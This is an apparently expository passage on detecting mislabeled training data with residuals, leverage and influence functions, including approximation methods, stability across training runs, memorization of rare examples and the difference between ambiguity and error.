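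This shift makes wrong labels harder to find with class-relative methods. Once a network has moved a dog image labeled "cat" in among the cats in feature space, the image is close to its recorded class. It is now unusual mainly for a dog, but a detector that uses only the recorded label does not compare it with dogs.

In *Memorization-Dilation*, Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022) trained large networks on pairs of classes with 2.5% to 40% label noise. They measured memorization by how far each mislabeled training image's features were from the average features of test images from its true class. The larger these distances were, the more the test images' features spread out within each class. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to give very different features to similar images, which makes its treatment of new images less consistent.

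The shift is not always complete. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that mislabeled examples often kept features more similar to those of their true class. One of its tests used BERT, a pretrained language model, on movie reviews with 10% of the labels wrong. The proposed explanation is that a large model memorizes a few errors without changing much else. The two studies differ in noise rate, type of data and pretraining, so they do not show which of these matters most.

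It probably also matters when in training the features are saved. In Baygorrea and Gomes's digit experiments, memorization began around epochs 10 to 12. Features saved earlier should still reflect the true digit, although the researchers tracked predictions and did not measure feature distances. Chaudhry and colleagues trained their pretrained networks for at most 16 epochs and kept the version that did best on validation data, which may have limited memorization.

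Fan and Li measure how much an image's similarity to other images changes from the early layers to the late ones, and use this as evidence about whether its label is correct. Among CIFAR-100 images with similar losses, those that changed less were more likely to have correct labels. The difference was largest where the loss gave little evidence that the label was correct. But correctly labeled images near a class boundary can also change a lot, so Fan and Li use this measure only together with the loss.

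### When the score contains the label

Li, Li and Chen report an AUROC of 0.970 for finding wrong labels in CIFAR-10 with a score they describe as equivalent to leverage. They changed 10% of the 50,000 training labels. The 20% of images with the highest scores included 94.1% of the errors, so about 47% of that group was mislabeled. On average, mislabeled images scored about five times as high as correctly labeled ones.

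Li, Li and Chen took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10, so the features entering that layer could not change to fit the wrong labels. They do not say whether they chose the 5,000 mislabeled images at random. If they did, a score based on those features alone would have an AUROC within about 0.01 of 0.5, so a score that reaches 0.970 must also depend on the labels.

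The score is

self-influence = φᵀQ⁻¹φ

where φ is a list of numbers describing the example and Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training set, plus a small constant on the diagonal. If φ contained only the input features, this would be ordinary leverage multiplied by the number of examples, apart from the effect of that constant. The main text of the paper defines φ as the gradient of the network's output, which need not involve the label. The appendix on implementation defines it as the gradient of the loss, which does.

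For the last layer, the gradient of the loss is each entry of the residual multiplied by each input feature. The layer has 513 inputs, counting a constant, and 10 outputs, which gives the 5,130 numbers in φ. With two classes, it simplifies to

φ = (p − y)x

where p is the predicted probability of class 1, y is the label and x is the list of input features. For the alumni email, where p was 0.1, the wrong label changes φ from 0.1x to −0.9x, which makes it nine times as long. With Q held fixed, the score is 81 times as high, because φ appears in it twice.

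The score in the appendix is therefore a form of influence, and when labels are flipped at random, its ability to detect errors depends on the residual. Leverage could still improve or worsen the ranking, but Li, Li and Chen's experiment does not show which, because they do not compare their score with the residual alone or the loss alone.

Another reading of the main text, in which φ is the gradient of the recorded class's logit, could also explain the high AUROC. φ would then contain the input features in the positions for that class and zeros elsewhere. The score would still use the label, because it would measure how unusual the features are among examples with the same recorded label, much like the class-relative methods above.

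The result still shows that influence can find artificial errors well when the network cannot change its features to memorize them. It also supports a narrower version of the claim about low-density regions, which is that a wrong label can give an example an unusual gradient even if its input is ordinary. The paper's theorem does not establish more than this, since it concerns how sensitive influence estimates are to changes in the training data, not whether labels are correct.

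### Leverage in logistic regression

For a classifier, even leverage without the residual is not a pure measure of how unusual the input is. Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, extended the methods of linear regression to logistic regression. As Rodríguez, in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data*, explains, the hat matrix then includes a weight for each example. An example's leverage is

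h = p(1 − p) × xᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x

where p is the predicted probability of class 1, X contains the inputs of all the examples and W has their weights, p(1 − p), on its diagonal. The weight is largest, 0.25, at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as the prediction becomes certain. A confident prediction changes little when the model's weights move slightly, so an example's label has little pull on it.

SAS's manual *The LOGISTIC Procedure* warns that leverage may be greatly reduced when the predicted probability p is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9. An input far from the rest can then have low leverage. This matters because the most obvious label errors are those that contradict a confident prediction. If an email labeled spam has a predicted spam probability of 0.01, its weight in the leverage calculation, p(1 − p), is 0.0099. That is about 1/25 of the weight at p = 0.5, so a search for high leverage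 could miss the email.

Influence avoids this problem. The usual residual for such a model, the *Pearson residual*, is y − p divided by √(p(1 − p)). When the squared residual multiplies the leverage, the p(1 − p) in its denominator cancels the weight:

squared Pearson residual × h = (y − p)² × xᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x

For an email labeled spam:

| Predicted probability of spam | Weight in the leverage | Squared Pearson residual | Product of the two |
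|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99 | 0.98 |

The logistic version of Cook's distance contains this product, so an example that the model confidently gets wrong can still score high. An analyst can measure only how unusual an input is by dropping the example's own weight, which leaves xᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) defines this term as a separate quantity.

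Wojnowicz and colleagues applied an approximate version of this Cook's distance to 2.3 million software files that an automatic system had labeled clean or malicious. For about 150,000 of the files labeled clean, they had trust ratings for the software's maker. Makers with the highest rating had produced 5% of the most influential 0.1% of these files, 21% of the next most influential group and 31% of the rest. Influence separated trusted from untrusted files better than squared Pearson residuals did. The researchers also inspected the ten most influential files that were labeled clean but that the model classified as malicious, and found that eight were suspicious or harmful.

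These results suggest that influence can find real labeling errors, but they are weaker evidence that leverage helps. Obscure makers may produce unusual software that is correctly labeled clean, so leverage could improve the match with trust ratings without finding more errors. The inspection had no comparison group of files with large residuals but ordinary inputs, which could have shown whether wrong labels were more common among files with unusual inputs.

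## Self-influence in classifiers and neural networks

An exact formula gives the effect of deleting one example from a linear regression. Neural networks have no such formula, and retraining a network once per example takes too much computation for all but the smallest datasets. An *influence function* avoids retraining by estimating how a trained model would change if one example counted slightly more or less. *Self-influence* is the estimated effect of an example on the model's loss at that same example. A mislabeled example tends to have high self-influence because the other examples don't support its label, so the model's loss on it rises noticeably when it counts for less.

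### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from the robust statistics of the 1970s. Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). Their derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the average loss, where the gradient is zero.

Now let one example count slightly more, by adding ε times its loss to the average. If g is the gradient of that example's loss, the slopes at the old weights are now εg instead of zero, so the minimum has moved. How far it has moved depends on the *Hessian*, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how fast each slope changes as each weight moves. If the weights change by Δ, the slopes change by about HΔ. They must be zero again at the new minimum:

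εg + HΔ ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

Each of the n training examples contributes 1/n of the average, so deleting one corresponds to ε = −1/n. The weights then move by about H⁻¹g/n, and the loss at the deleted example rises by about gᵀH⁻¹g/n. The factor 1/n is the same for every example and does not affect the ranking, so the usual definition leaves it out:

self-influence = gᵀH⁻¹g

The earlier group of 100 nearly identical legitimate emails, 20 of them labeled spam, provides a check. Suppose the filter has a single adjustable number, the logit of spam for the whole group, and has learned p = 0.2. The gradient is p minus the label, which is −0.8 for a wrong label and 0.2 for a correct one. The Hessian is p(1 − p) = 0.16. Self-influence is therefore 0.64/0.16 = 4 for a wrong label and 0.04/0.16 = 0.25 for a correct one. Dividing by 100 gives the predicted effects of deletion:

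| Deleted email | Predicted rise in its loss | Actual rise after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly labeled | 0.0400 | 0.0412 |
| Correctly labeled | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

### Squared residual times leverage

In least squares, take half the squared residual as the loss. The gradient is then −ex, where e is the residual and x the list of features, and the Hessian is XᵀX/n. Substituting these gives

self-influence/n = e² × xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x = e²h

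This is the first-order score e²h from the linear regression tables.

In logistic regression, the gradient is (p − y)x and the Hessian is XᵀWX/n, where W again has the values p(1 − p) on its diagonal. The result is

self-influence/n = (y − p)² × xᵀ(XᵀWX)⁻¹x

This is the squared residual times a leverage-like term, the same product as in the logistic version of Cook's distance.

Koh and Liang tested whether influence calculations need both the training-loss factor and the inverse Hessian by leaving out each in turn. They used a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, and measured the influence of training images on the loss at a test image of a 7. Without the training-loss factor, many images that the model already fitted well seemed influential. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help and every image of a 1 seemed to hurt, because pixel values are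 never negative, but many of the harmful images were actually 7s.

Exact deletion in linear regression also involves division by 1 − h, which e²h lacks. The reason is that the Hessian includes the curvature of the example's own loss, which holds the fit close to the example's label. An example that counts slightly less still contributes nearly all of this curvature, but a deleted example contributes none. The derivation above ignores the change in curvature because it multiplies two small quantities, ε and Δ. Keeping it in least squares replaces XᵀX by XᵀX − xxᵀ, and

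(XᵀX − xxᵀ)⁻¹x = (XᵀX)⁻¹x/(1 − h)

which restores the missing division. The exact rise in the loss is then half of e²/(1 − h)² − e². At a leverage of 0.01, e²h is only 1.5% too low. At 0.92, the leverage of the outermost of the five points, it is too low by a factor of 84. The first-order score is therefore least accurate for the examples that most strongly determine their own predictions.

### Influence as label response times residual

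*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) shows that a similar product formula holds for any model trained to a minimum with squared error or logistic loss. The label response Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which prediction i changes with the label of training example j. For a logistic model, the prediction here means the logit. In linear regression, J is the hat matrix.

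The proof applies the argument above twice. If example j counts slightly more, the slopes shift in proportion to its loss gradient, which is −rⱼ times the gradient of the model's output, where rⱼ is the residual. If the label of example j rises slightly instead, the slopes shift in proportion to minus the output gradient alone. The Hessian then converts both shifts into changes in the weights and predictions in the same way, so the two effects differ only by the residual:

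influence of example j on prediction i = Jᵢⱼ × rⱼ

To first order, deleting an example therefore has the same effect as changing its label to the model's current prediction. In linear regression, exact deletion has the same effect as moving the label further, to the prediction of a model fitted without that example.

The loss at example j changes by the residual times the change in its own output. This brings in the residual a second time:

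self-influence/n = rⱼ² × Jⱼⱼ

Jⱼⱼ extends leverage to neural networks by measuring how strongly an example's label pulls its own prediction.

As a network approaches an exact fit to its labels, the residuals go to zero, and so does influence if the label response stays bounded. The labels may still control the predictions. Geertsema and Geertsema show this with kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and uses a penalty to avoid fitting every label exactly. As the penalty goes to zero, so do all the residuals and influences. But each training prediction approaches its own label, so its label response approaches 1, which corresponds to a leverage of 1 in linear regression.

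They also trained a small network on 2,000 MNIST images until it typically gave the recorded digit a probability of about 0.92. They then moved part of one image's label to another digit, continued training from the existing weights, and repeated this for different images. Label response predicted the resulting changes in test predictions with an R² of 0.92. The changes predicted from influence varied only a tenth as much as the actual ones. Influence also gave the same prediction whichever digit the label moved to, so it cannot suggest a replacement for a wrong label.

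A memorized wrong label can therefore have low self-influence. If the network raises the probability of a wrong label from 0.1 to 0.99, the squared residual falls from 0.81 to 0.0001. If the label response stays the same, self-influence also falls by a factor of 8,100. As with ordinary training residuals, the remedy is to compute the scores before the network memorizes its labels.

### Approximations for large networks

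The network that memorized random CIFAR-10 labels had 1.6 million weights, which was small even then. Its Hessian H would have about 2.6 trillion entries and take up 10 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Researchers therefore approximate the product H⁻¹g without storing H, or replace H with something simpler.

Most of these approximations are easier to compare if self-influence is split into separate directions in the space of weights. With suitably chosen directions, it is a sum:

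self-influence = sum over all directions of (gradient in that direction)²/curvature in that direction

Directions with little curvature can dominate this sum, and a network that has not fully converged may have directions with zero or negative curvature, where the formula fails. **Damping** adds a constant to every curvature. A constant of 0.01 changes the contribution of a direction with curvature 1 by only 1%, but cuts that of a direction with curvature 0.0001 to about a hundredth. With very heavy damping, the curvatures hardly matter and the score approaches a multiple of the gradient's squared length.

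Another common step is to replace H with the *Gauss–Newton Hessian*, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but ignores the curvature of the outputs as functions of the weights. This matrix never has negative curvature. In the MNIST test, the substitution lowered the R² of label response from 0.92 to 0.74.

**Iterative solvers** use the fact that multiplying H by a list of numbers takes about as long as computing a gradient. Conjugate gradients, one such solver, finds H⁻¹g by minimizing ½tᵀHt − gᵀt over t, and each of its steps goes through the whole training set. LiSSA adds up the series

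g + (I − H)g + (I − H)²g + …

where I is the identity matrix, and saves time by estimating H from one random example or a small batch at each step. For a wrongly labeled email in the group of 100, g is −0.8 and H is 0.16, so the exact answer is −5. The first ten terms add up to −4.1. Lower curvature makes the series converge more slowly, so stopping early acts much like extra damping.

A solver has to run only once to find which training examples influence one test prediction, because every training gradient can use the same result. Self-influence needs a separate run for each training example. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses **Arnoldi iteration** to find the few dozen directions in which the loss curves most, and ignores the rest. This is done once, and each example then needs only its gradient along those directions. On a network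 with 800,000 weights, LiSSA was about 10,000 times slower than Arnoldi iteration at computing self-influence. Arnoldi iteration also worked on models with up to 300 million weights and on 100 million training examples.

**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates each layer's curvature separately from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the curvature along each of the resulting directions. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a matrix of a trillion entries with two matrices of a million each. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) lists Kronecker-factored approximations among the methods that have made influence estimates possible for large language models.

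**TracIn** estimates influence over the course of training, without using the Hessian. A training step on example x moves the weights against the gradient of its loss, which changes the loss at another example z roughly in proportion to the dot product of the two examples' gradients. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved during training. For self-influence, z is x, so the score is a sum of squared gradient lengths.

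In a logistic spam filter, TracIn's self-influence at each checkpoint is the squared residual, (p − y)², times the squared length of the feature vector x. If each feature marks whether a word is present, the squared length is the number of distinct words in the email. With the same residual, an email with 400 distinct words therefore scores four times as high as one with 100, even if none of its words are unusual. But if a network later memorizes a wrong label, early checkpoints can still preserve that label's large residual.

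**TRAK** compresses gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix that roughly preserves their inner products. It estimates curvature in the compressed space and averages its results over several trained models. Its formula multiplies each training example's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label. Geertsema and Geertsema therefore expect TRAK scores to shrink as networks fit their labels, though they did not test this.

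| Method | Keeps | Drops |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients, LiSSA | Curvature in every direction | Accuracy where curvature is low, if stopped early |
| Arnoldi iteration | The directions with the most curvature | All other directions |
| EK-FAC | Approximate curvature within each layer | Interactions between layers |
| TracIn | Gradients from different stages of training | Curvature |
| TRAK | Curvature among compressed gradients, averaged over models | Detail lost in the compression |

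### The choice of layer

Computing gradients for every layer of a language model takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use only some layers. In an influential 2022 paper, Yeh and colleagues recommended the first layer, which turns words into lists of numbers called embeddings. Vitel and Chhabra tested this advice on four language models with a few hundred million to 7 billion weights, using eight standard language tasks with planted label errors. They scored training examples by their influence on validation examples, removed the worst-scoring 30%, and retrained the models. They repeated each test ten times.

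On Mistral 7B, the largest of the four models, the best layers led to 10–15% higher accuracy than the worst. The early and middle attention layers, which combine information from different words, usually did best, and the final classification layer usually did worst. But on the smallest model, RoBERTa-Large, the best result came from the last quarter of the attention layers. On Llama-3.2 1B, no combination of method and layer beat removing examples at random.

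The ranking of layers also depended on how Vitel and Chhabra combined the scores. They usually averaged influence over all validation examples, so a few very large values could dominate. When each validation example instead voted for the training examples that seemed most harmful to it, TracIn on Mistral's classification layer rose from 12th place to joint first. That layer's poor results were therefore partly due to averaging, and they don't show that its gradients lack information about wrong labels.

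### Whether the estimates match retraining

For logistic regression on MNIST, Koh and Liang found that the estimated change in test loss from deleting one training example closely matched the actual change after retraining. For a small image network with damping, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86, but Koh and Liang continued training from the existing weights instead of starting from scratch.

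Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) then argued that influence functions are fragile in deep learning. They found that the agreement with retraining depended strongly on a network's width and depth, on weight decay, on the solver and on the test example. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are fairly accurate but answer a different question. They traced the mismatch to five sources:

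1. Training from scratch can lead to a different minimum, while influence describes changes near the current weights.
2. Damping penalizes movement away from the current weights, which ordinary retraining does not.
3. If the original training stopped early, training again without an example also trains the network for longer, which changes all its predictions.
4. Influence assumes that the effect of deletion is proportional to how much of the example's share of the loss is removed.
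5. The solver finds H⁻¹g only approximately.

The first three sources caused most of the mismatch. For ResNet-20, an image network trained on MNIST, each changed the outputs by 4 to 5 units on average. The last two changed the outputs by at most 0.002.

Bae and colleagues also defined what influence does estimate. It is the effect on the current network of slightly raising its loss on one example, while penalizing changes to its predictions on the training data and to its weights. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function. For several networks, they compared influence estimates with three measures of the effect of removing an example. The table shows the correlations for changes in test loss on MNIST.

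| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | Penalized change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, one at a time, so the small and negative correlations are imprecise. It is still clear that influence estimated the penalized change well but did not reliably predict the result of retraining.

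Geertsema and Geertsema found experimental support for this explanation. They trained their networks until the slopes were almost zero and restarted from the same weights after each label change, which largely removes the first and third sources. First-order predictions of a label change's effect then had an R² of at least 0.99 on three tabular datasets with up to a million examples.

### Stability across training runs

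A self-influence score could describe one trained network accurately and still change after retraining. Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, trained the same language models twice with different starting weights, batch sizes and data orders. They computed self-influence with TracIn and Arnoldi iteration for several sets of layers, and compared the top 10% of examples in the two runs. They separately compared models with different architectures. Unrelated rankings would share about 10% of their top examples.

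| Comparison | Shared examples in the top 10% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, same model | 78–88% | 0.78–0.95 |
| Translation, same model | 41–65% | 0.73–0.90 |
| Question answering, small and large model | 42–68% | 0.43–0.63 |
| Question answering, two types of attention | 42–61% | 0.29–0.59 |

Earlier work on the influence of one example on another found an overlap of at most 33% and a rank correlation below 0.07. Self-influence is probably more stable because it is a sum of squares. Influence between two different examples is a sum of positive and negative terms, so a small change in the network can reverse its sign.

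*Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) explains that influence also depends on the examples' classes. In the last layer, the product of two examples' gradients is the product of their residuals times the product of their features. If both examples have the same label, the product of their residuals is positive, so the sign depends only on the features. If their labels differ, both factors can change sign. Influence across classes is therefore noisy and usually close to zero.

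Nguyen and colleagues measure an example's average influence on each class of a reference set and use the most harmful average as its score. They tested this on sentence pairs with planted errors, using a random part of the noisy training data as the reference set. Among the 20% of examples with the worst scores, 64% were mislabeled under the class-based method and 34% under the ordinary one. Self-influence compares an example only with itself, so it avoids the noise from other classes.

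The gap in the table between question answering and translation suggests that pretraining may also help. The question-answering models started from a pretrained network, while the translation model started from random weights. But the tasks also differed greatly in noise, and over 90% of the translation data was poor.

In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) report an unstable influence score in a small network trained on MNIST. One of the first two images of the digit 1 scored high when the network saw it early and much lower when it came later, although only the order of those two images had changed.

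They address this by defining influence as how easily an observer could tell training runs that include an example from runs that leave it out. The average effect of removing an example doesn't capture this. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten. The averages are equal, but removing the first example will usually help more if you train only once, while removing the second will help more if you keep the best of many runs.

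Hundreds of training runs for each example would take too much compute, so Panda and colleagues collect their evidence from a single run. After every epoch, they compare the gradient at a test example with the average gradient of a batch that includes the training example, and with that of a batch that does not. This produces two sets of values. They choose the cutoff that best separates the two sets and convert its error rates into an influence score, which is the distance between two bell curves in standard deviations. They also train a second network alongside the first and subtract its values to reduce the dependence between epochs.

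On Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, these scores varied 64% less between training runs than those of a method related to TracIn. The test measured influence on the model's opinions about a politician and abortion, and did not check whether the scores find mislabeled examples.

### Accurate estimates and useful rankings

Someone checking labels needs a ranking that puts wrong labels near the top. An accurate estimate of the effect of deletion does not guarantee this. In the five-point example, exact deletion ranks the wrong label first in only one of the two cases, and e²h, which is less accurate, ranks it first only in the other.

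Schioppa and colleagues got a similar result with a network of about 3,000 weights, small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They had randomly relabeled 20% of its MNIST training images. Using self-influence, they found more of the wrong labels when they kept only the directions with the most curvature than when they used the whole Hessian. They attribute this to directions with almost no curvature, where dividing by the curvature greatly magnifies small errors.

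Influence can also help find wrong labels in kinds of network where it agrees little with retraining. Bae and colleagues randomized the labels of 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set and checked the most influential images first. Both influence and the penalized change helped locate the wrong labels.

Ranking examples by more stable scores doesn't necessarily find more errors. When Panda and colleagues mislabeled 20% of the MNIST training images and ranked them by self-influence, their method's recall was on average 13.9% better than TRAK's and 3.8% better than influence functions'. It was only 0.05% better than TracIn's, even though TracIn's scores had varied much more between runs.

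Removing examples with high self-influence can improve a model considerably when much of the data is poor. Bejan and colleagues used 100 million German–English sentence pairs collected from the web and kept only the 10% with the lowest self-influence. This raised the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 21.4 to 30.5 on a separate set of news articles. They also removed 5% of the training examples from a question-answering dataset, which raised the model's F1 score on a different dataset from 20.6 to 23.5. When the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions, removing 10% lowered the score from 64.0 to 63.1.

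Some high-scoring examples are evidently useful, so Bejan and colleagues also tried keeping all the data and using an algorithm to set, during training, how often to draw from each range of scores. This raised the BLEU score to 31.4 and the F1 score on the original question-answering dataset to 64.3. On a dataset of toxic comments, it raised the F1 score from 67.4 to 70.6, while removing the highest-scoring 5% of examples had left the F1 score almost unchanged.

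Ambiguous, unusual and difficult examples can also have high self-influence, so these gains do not show that the removed examples were mislabeled. In the question-answering data, Bejan and colleagues shuffled the answers to 10% of the questions. Only 29% of these planted errors ranked in the top 20% by self-influence, only slightly more than the 20% expected by chance, but 94% ranked in the top 30%. About two-thirds of the examples between those cutoffs were therefore planted errors, which someone checking only the top 20% would have missed.

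The dataset also came with expert judgments of 205 questions, which let the researchers see where real errors ranked. None of the examples the experts marked as mislabeled was in the top 20% by self-influence, and most had low or middling scores.

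## Correct examples that score high and wrong labels that score low

Some correct examples score higher than wrong labels, and some wrong labels score lower than ordinary correct examples. A small spam filter shows how this happens, because all of its scores are simple fractions. The filter sorts similar emails into groups and predicts, for each group, the share of emails labeled spam. It also counts one imaginary email per group that is half spam, so that a small group cannot fully determine its own prediction. If k of a group's m emails are labeled spam, the prediction is

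(k + 0.5)/(m + 1)

This is linear regression with one weight per group and a penalty that pulls each weight toward 0.5. An email's leverage h is 1/(m + 1), its held-out residual is still e/(1 − h), and its first-order self-influence is e²h.

| Example | Leverage | Residual | Held-out residual | Self-influence × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated wrong label: the only email marked spam in a group of 100 legitimate ones | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 9.6 |
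| Rare but correct: the only Finnish email, rightly marked legitimate | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 31 |
| Ambiguous: a newsletter marked spam, in a group of 100 with 40 marked spam | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 3.6 |
| Consistent group error: one of 100 legitimate airline offers, all marked spam | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| Near-duplicate errors: one of three copies of an unusual legitimate message, all marked spam | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 3.9 |
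| For comparison: a correct email in the same group as the isolated wrong label | 0.01 | −0.015 | −0.015 | 0.002 |

The isolated wrong label has the largest residual, but the Finnish email has over three times as much self-influence. The ambiguous newsletter and the near-duplicate error have almost the same self-influence, although the newsletter's label reflects a preference and the other label is a mistake. The mislabeled airline offer has one-ninth the self-influence of the ordinary correct email.

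### Rare examples and the long tail

If the Finnish email were spam wrongly marked legitimate, its row would be the same. The filter has no other Finnish mail to compare it with, so the email's scores cannot show whether its label is right.

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of different species photographed from different angles. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so any training set contains many examples that are the only one from their subpopulation. Memorizing such an example helps if its subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, where n is the size of the training set, because more examples like it will probably turn up later. If the subpopulation is much rarer than that, memorizing the example gains almost nothing. A single example is not enough to tell these cases apart,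 so a learner has to memorize both kinds to benefit from the useful ones.

Feldman also calculated the cost of refusing to memorize. Let α be the frequency of a subpopulation. Each single example that the model fails to fit adds at least τ to the expected error, where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

τ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once in the training set. Feldman's numerical example has n = 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten balanced classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

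The argument also covers some wrong labels. If a rare example's recorded label is still the most likely one, memorizing it is the best policy, even though the label will sometimes be wrong. But in a large group, the other examples reveal the right label, and memorizing a wrong one can do harm.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that a model cannot predict a rare example's label from the rest of the data. According to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets.

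Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They defined an example's memorization score as the probability that a network predicts the example's label after training with it, minus the probability after training without it. Measuring this directly would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the data. For every example, they then compared the networks trained on it with the 30% or so that were not. They also used these networks to estimate how much each training image helped with each test image.

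About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Feldman and Zhang inspected images with scores near 1 and found that they were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabeled, so the removed set included wrong labels.

In a second, more selective test on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images that raised the chance of a correct prediction on some test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 such pairs of training and test images. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, averaged over 100 runs. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%.

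Part of this benefit comes from how the dataset was put together. The pairs with the strongest effects, above 0.4, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and a benefit from memorizing a near-copy of a test image is weak evidence that memorization helps with new photographs. But over 80% of the effects were below 0.4, and those pairs mostly showed similar objects in different photographs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

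A high score therefore justifies inspecting an example but not deleting it. If the label is wrong, correcting it preserves what may be the only example of its kind. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization, points out that self-influence is high for both useful rare examples and useless mislabeled ones, but only the useful ones strongly help the prediction of at least one test example. Telling them apart this way requires test examples from the same rare subpopulation, which a small test set may not contain.

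Even very large held-out residuals leave many correct labels among the suspects. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Human relabeling gave a clear verdict on 1,833 of them:

| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| The label is wrong | 61% |
| The label is right, but the image shows several labeled objects | 26% |
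| The label is right and the image shows one labeled object | 13% |

Only 11.1% of all validation labels were wrong by the same standard, so unanimous failure is strong evidence of an error. Deleting all of these images would still have removed over 700 correct labels. The result also depends on who relabels the images. The share of wrong labels among these images was 69% in a different relabeling project, and the two projects agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of the validation set.

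### Telling ambiguity from error

The newsletter's residual stays moderate however much data the filter has, because people disagree about this kind of mail. Separating ambiguity from error therefore takes more information about the labels, such as several annotations per example. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) uses soft labels, which give the probability, based on many annotations, that an object is present. It counts a pedestrian missing from the original labels as a clear error if the soft label is above 0.8, and as somewhat ambiguous if it is between 0.5 and 0.8. A follow-up on the same kind of data, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), also found objects that the original labels recorded as certain although their soft labels were between 0.5 and 0.8.

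Votes alone can falsely suggest that labels are wrong when the boundary between two classes is vague. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), people sorted camera frames by how much cloud blocked the view. Frames that the reference annotator had called "cloudy" received 59% of their votes for the next class, "obscured", and only 21% for "cloudy". The annotator and the voters probably drew the line between the classes in different places, since the reference came from one person, the voters were applying written rules that left room for judgment, and the same confusion appeared in every session.

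Annotators' explanations provide better evidence. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators label sentence pairs, explain their labels, and later judge their own explanations. They used these judgments to test several ways of ranking labels by how likely they are to be wrong. The table gives average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) and the number of errors among the 100 most suspicious of the 878 labels.

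| Ranking by | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| Low average probability during training | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-4's ratings of the explanations | 31.3% | 46 |
| Few votes from 100 crowd workers | 32.5% | 35 |
| Few votes from the four annotators | 40.8% | 42 |
| Few approvals from the other annotators | 46.5% | 47 |

The probability during training, which works like an early-loss score, did only a little better than chance. Roughly half of its top 100 were valid labels on sentence pairs that had more than one valid label, so its main failure was ranking ambiguous examples as errors. The score came from a small classifier trained on only 500 sentence pairs, and a larger training set might have helped. But when the researchers ranked labels by the four annotators' votes and used this score to break ties, average precision rose to 50.4%,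 the highest of all.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the same annotations under two definitions of error: a label that departs from the consensus, and a label that its own annotator later rejected. Under the first definition, the odds of an error were nine times higher on ambiguous pairs, partly because the researchers identified those pairs from the annotations themselves. Under the second, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous pairs. Annotators who gave an unusual label to an ambiguous pair tended to stand by it.

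Chew and colleagues also found that how often annotators rejected their own labels varied greatly by annotator but hardly by sentence pair. The study had only four annotators, so the size of this effect is uncertain. If it holds more widely, it would limit the usefulness of residual, leverage and influence, because none of them takes into account who provided a label.

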